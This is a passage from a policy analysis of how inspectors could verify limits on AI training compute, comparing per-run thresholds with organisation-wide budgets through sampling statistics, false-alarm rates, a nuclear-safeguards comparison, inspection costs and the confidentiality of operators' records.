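The per-run condition is stricter still if the rule counts a model's training compute cumulatively, because an operator could declare a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then secretly continue it with another 4 × 10^25. To rule this out, the inspector has to keep unaccounted compute below the threshold minus the largest declared run. In this case, that difference is 0.3% of the organisation's total.

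Direct detection avoids these conditions, because an inspector who samples memory snapshots does not need to know the organisation's total compute. Whether a per-run threshold requires more or less precision than a budget therefore depends on whether the inspector has a working method of direct detection.

### The European Commission's margin of error

The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. This margin is set out in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which accompany the part of the EU AI Act that contains the 10^25 threshold. The Commission allows it because precise estimates can be difficult, for example when a developer has to make one before training ends. Developers must also document their assumptions and the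 uncertainties. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), and the Commission can now impose fines.

An error of 30% matters only for models near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Reported figures between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leave this doubt about which side of the threshold a model is on. Erben, Heim and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and a 30% error should seldom change which models are picked.

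Developers may still find it hard to estimate their compute to within 30%. Honest estimates from the hardware and from the model can differ by a factor of two, in which case they can't both be within 30% of the truth. Synthetic data adds another difficulty, because the Commission wants a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 to include the compute for all 100. Erben, Heim and colleagues point out that the proportion discarded varies with the quality filter, so a regulator can't work out the compute from the size of the finished dataset.

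The Commission also excludes recomputation, which can add a third to the operations that chips perform. If a regulator metered the chips, its FLOP count could therefore exceed the total in a correct report by more than the permitted margin.

The 30% applies to one model and relies on its developer's judgement. An error of 30% in the whole organisation's total would be 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, equal to 38 runs of 10^26 FLOP. If the errors in separate estimates are independent, they partly cancel when the estimates are added. Suppose the organisation's year consisted of 126 jobs, each just under 10^26 FLOP, and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 30%. The standard deviation of the sum would be only about 2.7%, but that is still more than three runs of 10^26 FLOP. If all 126 estimates used the same mistaken figure for utilisation, the resulting errors would not cancel.

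An inspector also could not enforce a training-only budget by adding up these reports, because the Commission's count leaves out exploratory research that improves training methods. Such research is much of the work that the budget is meant to limit.

### When scattered compute could serve one run

An inspector who uses subtraction assumes that an operator could use all unaccounted compute for a single run. This assumption is safe but often too pessimistic.

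If a power sensor reads 5% too high, the inspector will count operations that no chip performed and that can't be used to train a model. Without a better sensor, the inspector can't tell this error from real spare capacity.

Real spare capacity can be hard to use if it is thinly spread. If a million chips were each free for 0.8% of the time, about 11 minutes a day, an operator would have to load the secret model onto thousands of chips at once, train it for a few minutes and remove it, every day. It would be much easier to complete the declared work on 992,000 chips, claim that it used all million, and run the secret training on the other 8,000 all year. A small error spread across the inspector's records can therefore hide a group of chips in one hall.

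Detailed records make this harder. If the inspector knows only the organisation's total, the 8,000 chips are well within a 5% error, but if the inspector has tied every declared job to particular servers, those chips have no verified job, and a 5% error on each server can't explain that.

Accounting for each cluster separately has a similar effect. A cluster of 10,000 H100s performs 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a 5% error could hide only 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far less than the prohibited run requires. But an operator with sixteen such clusters could still complete the run by secretly using 500 chips in each and linking them with dedicated fibre. The inspector can therefore judge clusters separately only if the connections between them are too slow for training, or if the clusters belong to operators who would not cooperate with each other.

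Under an organisation-wide budget, it makes no difference whether those 8,000 chips work on one model or on sixteen unrelated experiments.

### Sampling to find a run and sampling to estimate a total

Random sampling gives a way to test the premise that finding one violation takes less measurement than establishing a total. For the 10^26 run among a million chips, about 100 snapshots give a 95% chance of detection. To estimate what share of an organisation's compute goes to research, the inspector needs:

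samples = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

The number of samples needed is 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the true share, d is the acceptable error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. If the share is near one half, as OpenAI's reportedly was in 2025, an estimate to within one percentage point requires 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01², or about 9,600 samples. With 100 samples, the estimate could be wrong by about ten points in either direction.

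The inspector can also estimate total compute by measuring how much a random sample of chips did over the year. The number of samples then depends on how much the chips differ. The table assumes that the standard deviation of their output is half the average:

| What the inspector wants to know | Precision | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a 10^26 run took place | 95% chance of detection | about 100 |
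| Total compute | Within 5% | about 380 |
| Research compute, if it is half the total | Within 5% of the research compute | about 1,500 |
| Share of compute used for research | Within one percentage point | about 9,600 |
| Total compute, precisely enough to rule out a 10^26 run | Within 0.8% | about 15,000 |

The premise holds, but the difference is smaller than the comparison between 100 and 9,600 suggests. A government that accepts a 5% margin on a total-use budget needs about four times as many samples as it would for detection. Even 9,600 samples would need only about ten inspectors, at the 1,000 chips a year that Shavit allowed for each. The largest number in the table is for a per-run threshold that the inspector enforces by subtraction.

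More samples reduce random error but do nothing about a systematic error in classification. Suppose half the organisation's compute is research, and the inspector mistakes 5% of research for serving and 1% of serving for research. The measured share will approach:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 48%

The missing two percentage points come to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and taking more samples would not recover them. An inspector who knew both error rates could correct for them. But the operator chooses which jobs to disguise, so error rates from earlier tests may not apply.

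Detection tolerates the same weakness better. In one of the studies of power-based classifiers, the detection rate for some disguised training fell to 43%. If each snapshot from the prohibited run had only that chance of being recognised, the inspector would need about 240 snapshots instead of 100. Extra samples can make up for a classifier that often fails, as long as its failures are independent and the disguise does not work every time. This difference in error tolerance supports the premise more than the sample sizes do.

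A total-use budget avoids this particular error, but a sensor that reads 5% too low on every chip would cause a similar one.

### Missed violations and false alarms

An inspector has to decide how large an unexplained gap must be before it counts as a possible violation. A low alarm level catches more violations but also accuses more honest organisations. To see how severe this trade is, suppose that errors in the organisation's yearly total are random, with a standard deviation of 1%, or 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP:

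| Unexplained FLOP that triggers an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a hidden 10^26 run | Chance of detecting a 5% overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10^26 | 0.6% | 4% | 99.4% |
| 2.1 × 10^26 | 5% | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 35% | 65% | over 99.9% |

With a suitable alarm level, the inspector would almost never miss a breach of the budget or accuse an honest organisation of one. No alarm level is satisfactory for the hidden run, because detecting it 95% of the time would mean accusing about 80% of honest organisations.

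If the inspector wants at most a 5% chance each of a false alarm and a missed violation, the violation has to be at least 3.29 times the standard deviation of the error. Detecting a 10^26 run then requires a standard deviation of at most 0.24% of the yearly total, while detecting a 5% overrun allows up to 1.5%. When the errors are random, keeping unaccounted compute just below the threshold is therefore not enough for the inspector to tell a violation from noise.

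Frequent checks increase the number of false alarms. If an inspector checks an honest organisation every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

Direct detection produces false alarms too. If 1% of innocent snapshots fail to match their training records, perhaps because of a software fault, 100 innocent snapshots have a 63% chance of including at least one mismatch. But each mismatch concerns a particular chip at a particular time, so the inspector can ask for the missing record or repeat the test. By contrast, a 1% gap in an organisation's total does not show the inspector where to look.

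### Responding to an ambiguous finding

Many findings will be too uncertain to justify either a penalty or a clean report. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses, starting with a request for clarification. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission where experts from each side can quickly resolve misunderstandings and technical violations.

If doubts remain, the inspector can investigate the site, activity or employees concerned, for example by taking more random samples there. This may mean re-running one piece of training if a snapshot is suspicious, or checking the whole organisation's meters and job records if there is a gap in the total. Because an investigation takes their time and money too, honest operators have a reason to keep careful records.

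The next step is to reveal more information. A compliance test might normally show only whether the operator passed, but the two sides could agree to let it show more. They could also let people, not just automated programs, examine the operator's declarations, starting with the operator's own staff. In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that some or all of the operator's clusters shut down during the investigation. This would have a high economic cost, and it would stop any violation on the declared clusters but not on hidden ones.

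Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter an operator from committing several violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. Such penalties suit a budget well, because a government could deduct part of the unexplained compute from the next year's ceiling. They are harder to apply to a ban on large runs. If the inspector thinks there is a 30% chance that a prohibited model exists, a small fine would leave any such model in place.

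### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with small errors at large plants. The European Nuclear Society's glossary defines *material unaccounted for* as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to establish that nobody has diverted a "significant quantity" of nuclear material during an accounting period. This is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

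At a hypothetical plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium from spent fuel each year, a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. One significant quantity is 0.1% of the plant's yearly output, compared with 0.8% for a 10^26 run in the million-chip organisation. To detect the loss of 8 kg with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the loss, inspectors would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the yearly output.

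The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), in which the operator of a plant that handles material in bulk removes some of it and relies on measurement uncertainty to hide the loss. A compute operator could similarly hide a job in the uncertainty about utilisation. The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which the operator takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up to one. A 10^26 run resembles abrupt diversion if it uses 290,000 H100s for ten days, and protracted diversion if it uses 8,000 for a year.

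Besides checking accounts, IAEA inspectors use seals and surveillance, take environmental samples and check the design of plants. How often they check depends partly on how quickly an operator could turn diverted material into weapon components, which ranges from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 1–3 months for plutonium in spent fuel. Speed matters for compute too, because if an operator completed the prohibited run in ten days, an inspector who balanced the accounts once a year might not learn of it until the model had been in use for months.

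Nuclear safeguards also have published standards for measurement uncertainty, the *International Target Values 2010*. *Statistical error model based and GUM based analysis* (2022) arose from a meeting to review them, where experts found that different groups of specialists still needed to reconcile their methods of estimating uncertainty. Compute accounting is much newer, and inspectors would first have to agree on what accuracy to expect from its meters and models.

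A significant quantity reflects how much material a nuclear explosive might need, including losses in manufacture, but no known amount of compute has a comparable meaning. Baker and colleagues deliberately don't define "large" exactly, because a slightly smaller cluster can do the same job in slightly more time, and a small difference in compute usually makes only a small difference to a model's performance. Missing a run 10% above the threshold is therefore little worse than missing one just below it. Small errors matter less under a per-run threshold than under the nuclear rule, although this doesn't help an inspector whose error is large enough to hide a whole run.

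Diverted plutonium is also easier to combine than spare compute. One kilogram from each of eight plants makes a significant quantity, whereas spare chips at eight sites can train one model only if the operator can connect them. Plutonium can be stored for years, while unused chip-hours are lost. But an operator can save the weights of a partly trained model and continue training the next year, so small amounts of hidden compute can still add up.

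Inspectors can also measure nuclear material again. When a finding is ambiguous, the IAEA often re-establishes a facility's physical inventory, a process that Baker and colleagues describe as slow and expensive. Compute inspectors can recount chips, but they can't remeasure last year's FLOP, so they depend on the meter readings, hashes and training records that the operator kept at the time.

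## What monitoring costs inspectors and operators

Meter readings, hashes and training records cost money to produce, store and check. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to detect large runs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as a threshold falls, because more organisations could then breach it. Neither study compares the cost of a per-run threshold with that of an organisation-wide budget, so a comparison has to combine a few published figures with assumptions, such as a price of $2 for an hour of H100 time.

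### Where the costs arise

Some costs arise once, when governments open a register and operators install equipment. Others grow with the number of sites, chips or jobs:

| Cost | Per-run threshold | Total-use budget | Training-only budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Chip register, secure logging or meters, a trusted cluster for re-runs | Chip register and meters | Chip register, meters, a trusted cluster, rules for classifying work |
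| Each site | Visits, seals and cameras wherever a large run could take place | The same at every site the organisation uses | The same at every site the organisation uses |
| Each chip | Snapshots from a small sample | Readings from every chip or a larger sample | The same readings, plus a record of which job used the chip |
| Each job | Records of all training, of which inspectors test a few | Almost nothing | Records and a classification for every job |

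An ownership cap has only the register and the site visits to pay for, because nobody measures use.

Set-up costs depend mainly on the approach. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that could each verify compliance on its own: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Operators may have to replace chips that lack adequate security features. The strongest interception devices need redesigned hardware around the chips. Operators could fit sensors to existing servers, but inspectors would also need separate trusted clusters to analyse the results. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation.

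Approaches that rely on people are the cheapest to start, and they work best against large violations. Baker and colleagues doubt that they would reliably expose small-scale use of a powerful model, because so few people need to take part. A secret run on 29,000 chips needs many accomplices, while a researcher who labels an experiment as customer service may need only a few. Monitoring a training-only budget would therefore have to rely more on equipment.

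The equipment may still be affordable. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data-centre industry, puts the capacity of a typical new data centre at about 20 MW, enough for some 16,000 H100s in 2,000 servers. If a sensor in a tamper-evident case cost $1,000 per server, including installation, equipping the site would cost $2 million. That is 1–2% of the survey's estimate of $100–200 million for building such a site, excluding chips.

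A training-only budget and a total-use budget differ most in the work each job requires, because only the training-only budget requires jobs to be classified. The company cluster described in *BootSeer* would receive about 1.5 million jobs a year. At one minute per job, classifying them would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 full-time staff for a single cluster. Checking only the largest 3% would take 750 hours but would leave out many experiments, so software would have to do most of the classification.

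### How many sites there are

Pilz and Heim estimated in July 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW (both 70% intervals). A 10 MW site can power about 10,000 H100s and a 0.1 MW site about 100. On these estimates, lowering the cut-off from 10 MW to 0.1 MW would multiply the number of sites by 8 to 90.

These counts cover data centres of every kind, only a small fraction of which contain large AI clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the count above 10 MW is probably too low because it misses some sites that companies run for themselves and some in China.

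Newer counts suggest that the number of large sites has grown. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 large data centres run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2025. That exceeds the top of Pilz and Heim's range, even though these companies held only 48% of the world's data-centre capacity. Synergy gives no megawatt cut-off for "large", so the two counts are only roughly comparable. ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) adds 696 sites run by "neoclouds", cloud providers that specialise in AI, and forecasts 2,247 by 2035.

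A database from 451 Research lists more than 13,000 data centres of all sizes in 130 countries, including cryptocurrency sites. This is consistent with Pilz and Heim's estimate of 10,000 to 30,000, although a commercial database probably misses many small sites.

Inspectors would also have to plan for more large sites. According to *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026), companies had almost 1,500 large data centres in the pipeline worldwide in July 2026. Almost half were in the United States. Those would add about 45,000 MW of capacity, an average of roughly 60 MW each.

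The number of sites to monitor depends more on how low the threshold is and which organisations the rule covers than on whether the rule uses per-run thresholds or budgets. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 0.3 MW for 100 days, so a per-run threshold at that level would cover thousands of small sites. A budget could apply to only a few companies. The five largest owners hold 71% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 14.3 million. At 1 kW per H100-equivalent and 60 MW per site, those chips would occupy about 240 sites. The true number is probably higher, because companies spread AI chips among other equipment, but it should still be far below 10,000.

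### How many inspectors they would need

Nuclear safeguards give a rough idea of how much of inspectors' time monitoring could take. NEI Magazine reports that in 2023 IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, and spent more than 14,000 calendar days there. That averages two or three activities and about 11 days of inspectors' time per site. The IAEA gives almost the same numbers of activities and sites for 2024.

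If the agency still had the 280 inspectors it had in 2021, each spent about 50 days a year at sites. The rest of the year presumably went on travel, training and analysis. Suppose that data centres need the same number of days per site, that compute inspectors also spend 50 days a year at sites, and that each inspector costs $500,000 a year including support staff and equipment:

| Sites that inspectors visit | Number of sites | Inspectors | Cost per year |
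|---|---|---|---|
| AI sites of the five largest owners | about 240 | about 50 | $26 million |
| All data centres above 10 MW, 2023 estimate | 335–1,325 | 70–290 | $36–143 million |
| Large hyperscale and neocloud sites, 2025–26 counts | about 2,060 | about 440 | $220 million |
| All data centres above 0.1 MW, 2023 estimate | 10,000–30,000 | 2,200–6,500 | $1.1–3.2 billion |

AI sites might need less inspection time than nuclear ones. Many data centres have no AI chips, so an inspector could confirm this once and seldom return. Meters can send readings continuously, and a trusted server can check a chip's location remotely.

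But AI sites also change faster than nuclear sites. Operators replace servers throughout the year and move chips between jobs every day, while some nuclear material stays in sealed containers for years. Compute inspectors also have to look for hidden cables, unmetered generators and signs of tampering. The nuclear average includes many minor locations, so it may be too low for a data centre with 300,000 chips.

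The time inspectors spend at each site can affect staffing as much as the number of sites does. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors initially have continuous physical access to the chips. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night would take five people per site, assuming each works eight-hour shifts 220 days a year. The 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW would therefore need 1,700 to 6,600 inspectors, about as many as periodic visits to every site above 0.1 MW would take.

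Both kinds of limit also require a search for hidden sites. If satellite images led inspectors to 10,000 ordinary buildings that looked suspicious, and each took one day to rule out, the visits would occupy another 200 inspectors for a year.

For a single large organisation, site visits would cost much the same under any of the limits. A million H100s at 60 MW per site would occupy about 17 sites. Inspectors would probably visit all 17, whether they wanted a hundred snapshots to detect a large run or several hundred readings to estimate total compute. At 11 days per site, this would take about four inspectors. Detecting only large runs saves effort because inspectors do less work on each visit and there are fewer samples to analyse.

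### The US estimate of the reporting burden

The US government has estimated what reporting would cost companies. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that covered both large training runs and large clusters (Federal Register, 2024). A company would notify the Bureau every quarter if it exceeded the Executive Order 14110 threshold for either one, or planned to do so within six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.

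The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. For 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months' work for one person.

CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, objected that the 333-hour estimate "vastly underestimates" the effort. It proposed reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions, and warned that quarterly reports would also burden the Bureau, which would have to review them quickly. CCIA offered no figure of its own, and its members had an interest in lighter reporting, but the estimate may well have been too low. It would give each company only 83 hours a quarter to answer questions about its training plans, cybersecurity, control of model weights and safety tests, and to correct or clarify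 its answers.

Even if the companies needed ten times as many hours, monitoring would cost them far less than training. At $150 an hour, they would spend a combined $7.5 million a year, while one training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $139 million.

These hours are a poor guide to the cost of verification. Companies would have reported on themselves, and the estimate leaves out inspectors and meters. Most of the questions were about security and safety, so the estimate also doesn't show the cost of counting FLOP. An organisation-wide budget might require fewer written answers than this rule, but it would require a running total of compute, which cloud providers could compile largely from billing records.

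When President Trump revoked the executive order, he removed the instruction to collect this information. But the Bureau's power to demand it came from a separate law, the Defense Production Act, so another administration could propose requiring similar reports without a new law from Congress.

### Re-running jobs and storing records

Operators would also have to give up some computing time so that inspectors could repeat parts of declared jobs. The cost depends on how often the operator saves checkpoints, because an inspector has to repeat at least the training between two of them. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days that trains a model with a trillion parameters. At 14 bytes per parameter, which includes the extra numbers needed to resume training, each checkpoint takes up 14 terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte:

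| Checkpoints | Storage for the whole run | Compute to repeat one interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | $670,000 | $58,000 |
| Every day | $28,000 | $1.4 million |

Saving checkpoints every hour adds about $640,000 in storage costs but cuts the cost of the first re-run alone by $1.3 million. Even then, storage is only 0.5% of the cost of the run. An operator could reduce the storage cost further by deleting checkpoints once an inspector had finished with them.

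The number of re-runs depends on how many random samples the inspector needs: for a million H100s, about 100 to detect a 10^26 run, or 1,500 to estimate research compute to within 5%. Suppose that half the samples come from serving, where repeating a request costs almost nothing. Suppose also that each remaining sample requires the inspector to repeat one hour of work on 10,000 chips:

| Purpose | Re-runs of training or research | H100-hours | Cost | Share of the year's compute |
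|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 10^26 run | 50 | 0.5 million | $1 million | 0.006% |
| Estimate research compute within 5% | 750 | 7.5 million | $15 million | 0.09% |
| Estimate the research share within one percentage point | 4,800 | 48 million | $96 million | 0.5% |

Detection here uses one-fifteenth as much compute as a training-only budget with a 5% margin, but both use less than a thousandth of the organisation's compute. A total-use budget might need no re-runs if the inspector trusts the meters.

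The larger expense may be the trusted cluster used for the re-runs. The 50 re-runs would occupy about 57 H100s all year, and the 750 re-runs about 860. Both sides would have to inspect and guard this hardware, and protecting the operator's secrets there would add to the cost.

To make inference repeatable, an operator has to store requests and answers. A million tokens of text take up about 4 megabytes, which would cost $0.00008 to store at $20 per terabyte. If serving those tokens costs $1, storage adds about 0.01% to the cost. Backup copies would multiply this figure, and images and video take much more space than text. For text services, though, the cost of storage is unlikely to be a serious objection to either kind of limit.

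### Who would pay

The simplest arrangement is for operators to pay for their own meters, records and re-runs, and governments to pay the inspectors. Large companies could easily absorb such costs, but small organisations could not, because an inspector's visit costs about the same however many chips are in the building.

If AI sites cost as much to inspect as nuclear sites, each would cost about $108,000 a year. That is about $11 per chip at a site with 10,000 H100s, but $1,080 per chip at a site with 100, or 6% of the cost of renting the chip for a year. A university with one small cluster might also have to hire someone to keep better records.

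A high threshold avoids most of this burden. The Commerce Department certified that its proposed rule would not significantly affect small organisations, because they seldom have enough computing power to exceed the thresholds. Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds could still burden open-source projects. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would affect few projects without a wealthy backer, since a run of that size costs about $139 million. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so a well-funded start-up or university group could exceed a threshold set at that level.

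A budget can spare small organisations by applying only above a certain capacity. Governments could also charge operators in proportion to their chips instead of their sites. The highest estimate for inspecting every site above 0.1 MW is $3.2 billion a year. Spread across all 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the charge would be about $160 each, less than 1% of a year's rental. The five largest owners would pay 71% of the total. Owners of small clusters would still have to spend time on visits and records.

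Most of the equipment also needs more research before it is ready, and somebody has to pay for it. Baker and colleagues list research funding among the main unmet needs, and suggest that it could come from government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency. They also call for pilot programmes. The UK AI Security Institute has already run one with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, which used chips' security features to test models' safety confidentially but did not count compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) still leave implementation details and cost reduction to future work. A pilot at one working data centre could record the hours that inspectors and staff spend on each task, and those records would replace the weakest assumptions in any estimate of what either limit would cost.

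## What monitoring reveals about a business

Monitoring also reduces operators' secrecy. Records that let an inspector check a compute limit could show a competitor when a company will launch its next model, or which line of research it is prioritising. In an agreement between rival states, the inspector may work for a government that wants to steal the information in those records. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, assumes, as a worst case, that the inspector's side is trying to take the operator's model weights, code and training data.

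### Five levels of disclosure

An inspector might receive five kinds of information, listed here from least to most sensitive:

| Information | What a competitor could learn | What a rival state could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Site locations | Where the company is expanding | Where to send spies, or what to attack in a war |
| Chip counts | Hardware costs, and the largest run the company could attempt | The country's computing capacity, and whose chips it depends on |
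| Use over time | Customer demand, and when a large training run began | How soon a new model may be ready |
| Job records | How the company divides its research among projects | Which projects are worth stealing |
| Code, data and weights | The training method and the finished product | The same, with the ability to run the model itself |

A competitor gains little from learning the location of a very large data centre, because such buildings are hard to hide. It learns more from chip counts. If it knows that a company has 100,000 H100s, it can work out that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take the company at least 29 days at 40% utilisation.

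More detailed records of compute use reveal more about a business. One total per quarter shows how fast a company is growing but not when it trained a model, whereas a meter that takes two readings a second can show the regular rise and fall in power during a training run. Kimpson and colleagues model inference without this regular pattern, because the mix of requests changes at every step and spreads the variation in power over a wide range of frequencies. A competitor with the detailed readings could therefore often tell training from inference without seeing any job records. An inspector who needs only a total can prevent this by having the meter release only the sum of its readings.

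Job records show how research is going. If the jobs on one project grow from 100 chips to 1,000 and then 10,000 within a few months, a competitor can guess that the idea works. Code, data and weights reveal the idea itself. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, so a thief could carry it on an ordinary drive, and a description of a new training method might fit on one page.

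### One company under three rules

Imagine a company with 100,000 H100s that run all year at 40% utilisation. For six months, it uses 3,000 of them to test a new training method that it wants to keep secret. The project's several hundred experiments together use about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.5% of the company's compute for the year. None of them comes near a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Under a total-use budget, the inspector reads the meters and learns that the company performed about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP. This total covers all the company's compute, including the secret project, but the inspector does not examine individual jobs and so cannot distinguish the project from customer service.

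Under a training-only budget, someone has to classify every job. If the inspector checks 1,500 random samples, enough to estimate research compute to within about 5%, around 22 of them will come from the secret project. The company could avoid opening those jobs to inspection by admitting they were research, since an inspector has little reason to doubt a claim that counts against the budget. It would reveal that it had used 13 million chip-hours for research, but not what the research was.

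The company must prove that the rest of its compute served customers, so the most intrusive checks would be on customers' requests and the model's answers. Conceding that some compute was used for research also stops working if the rule exempts some research, such as safety work, because an inspector then has to find out what each project was about.

The inspector needs 37 random memory snapshots to have a 95% chance of detecting a single run of 10^26 FLOP, which would be 7.9% of the company's compute for the year. There is a 43% chance that at least one of the 37 comes from the secret project. If so, the company has to produce the training record for that experiment, including its code, data and weights. This inspector examines far fewer jobs than one enforcing a training-only budget, but may have to look more closely at the company's most valuable work.

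If the inspector instead ruled out a large run by subtraction, this company would have to explain about 92% of its compute. It could leave the secret project in the unexplained 8%, where the project would fit even if the measurements were wrong by 5%. A larger company would have to explain a larger share, and one with OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 would have to explain more than 99.5%.

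Full accounting is therefore not necessarily more intrusive than detecting large training runs when a budget covers total use, because it needs data on all compute but little detail about any of it. It is more likely to be more intrusive when the budget covers only training, though the main risk then is to customers' privacy.

### Reporting totals and using cloud providers

The simplest protection is to report only totals. A competitor could still follow the company's growth, but would learn nothing about individual projects. Cankaya expects totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, to be too coarse to expose covert development. Totals also cannot verify some of his example rules, including requiring approval for every model before use and banning certain uses. The objection is weaker for a compute budget, which limits the total itself, but an inspector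 still needs evidence that the reported figure is true.

A cloud provider can supply some of that evidence without giving the government its customers' records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that providers can probably use data they already have to determine whether a large job was training or inference, and how much compute it used. The government might then see only the type of job and the amount of compute. Checking a customer's code or training data is largely impossible without looking at confidential material.

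This arrangement still exposes the customer's information to the provider, which may also be a competitor. Google, for example, rents chips to other developers while training its own models. But the provider already sees much of this information in running its service, so the extra risk comes mainly from any new data it has to collect for the inspector.

### Analysing the evidence on site

Cankaya proposes a system that would let an inspector check individual jobs without taking confidential data out of the building:

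1. Network taps, devices attached to the data links, record what passes in and out of the AI servers.
2. The inspector receives only signed hashes of these recordings. The operator keeps the recordings themselves.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator brings the matching data into an isolated computing environment on the site.
4. Computers there analyse the data, partly by re-running the job, and release an answer in a format that both sides have agreed on.

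The two sides do not have to trust the same chips, because several simple devices from different supply chains calculate the hashes and each side can compare the results. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design is a working draft, and he invites experts to find its faults.

The operator still has to let new equipment handle its most confidential traffic. An attacker could tamper with the equipment before delivery or recruit an inspector or a guard. Cankaya suggests using teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. He also wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a technical fault that looks like cheating.

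Network taps can monitor only the chips they are connected to, so an inspector would still need a complete inventory of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes recording a cluster's traffic in a similar way, does not address undeclared compute. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting connection speeds, which is simpler because nobody has to analyse the traffic. In experiments with AI chips, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* found that such limits affect training and inference differently.

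Another option is confidential computing. The chip keeps code and data in a protected area that even its owner cannot read, and it confirms which program ran. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that existing versions did not support jobs that use several AI chips, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. Rival states may also refuse to rely on a chip maker in the other country. Cankaya doubts that these states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own.

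### How much could leak

An operator that lets an inspector's computer analyse its data needs to know how much that computer could secretly send out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Cankaya, 2026) addresses the closely related problem of stopping an operator from smuggling data past the network taps, for example by radio, by sound or through the power cables. Cankaya estimates that metal enclosures, power filters, jammers and sensors could limit such leaks to a few kilobits per second. The same barriers could surround the inspector's computer.

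The parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight server racks worth $32 million, or about 0.1–0.5% of the hardware's price. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype. The estimate also excludes guards and inspections, which could cost more than the parts. Searching ten racks for hidden transmitters would mean disassembling or destroying tens of millions of dollars of hardware each time.

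The barriers protect a company's model weights much better than its ideas. At a leak rate of 5 kilobits per second, a thief would need more than three years to copy a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each. A one-page description of a training method contains about 24,000 bits, so copying it would take about five seconds.

Anthropic already relies on the size of model weights to protect them. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, the company limits how much data can leave its servers, so that stealing a model would take a long time. Weights could still leave in the text that the models produce for customers, which a company cannot restrict without restricting its service. That text amounts to about a terabyte a day, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model. Rinberg and colleagues propose re-running a sample of the answers with the same random seed, the number that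 fixes the model's random choices. A piece of the weights sent in place of a real answer would then stand out.

### Re-running jobs on the operator's own hardware

An operator can avoid the risk of leaks by re-running the sampled jobs on its own computers. The inspector then compares hashes to confirm that the re-run produced the recorded output, but cannot read the code. This makes it hard to tell training from inference, because the inspector sees only the size of the inputs and outputs and the amount of compute used.

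*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) argues that these sizes are enough to rule out a frontier training run. The paper calls a workload compartmentalised if the operator can split it into separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of compute. Inference is naturally compartmentalised because each answer depends on a fixed model and one customer's request. Each training step builds on all the steps before it, so training can't be split this way.

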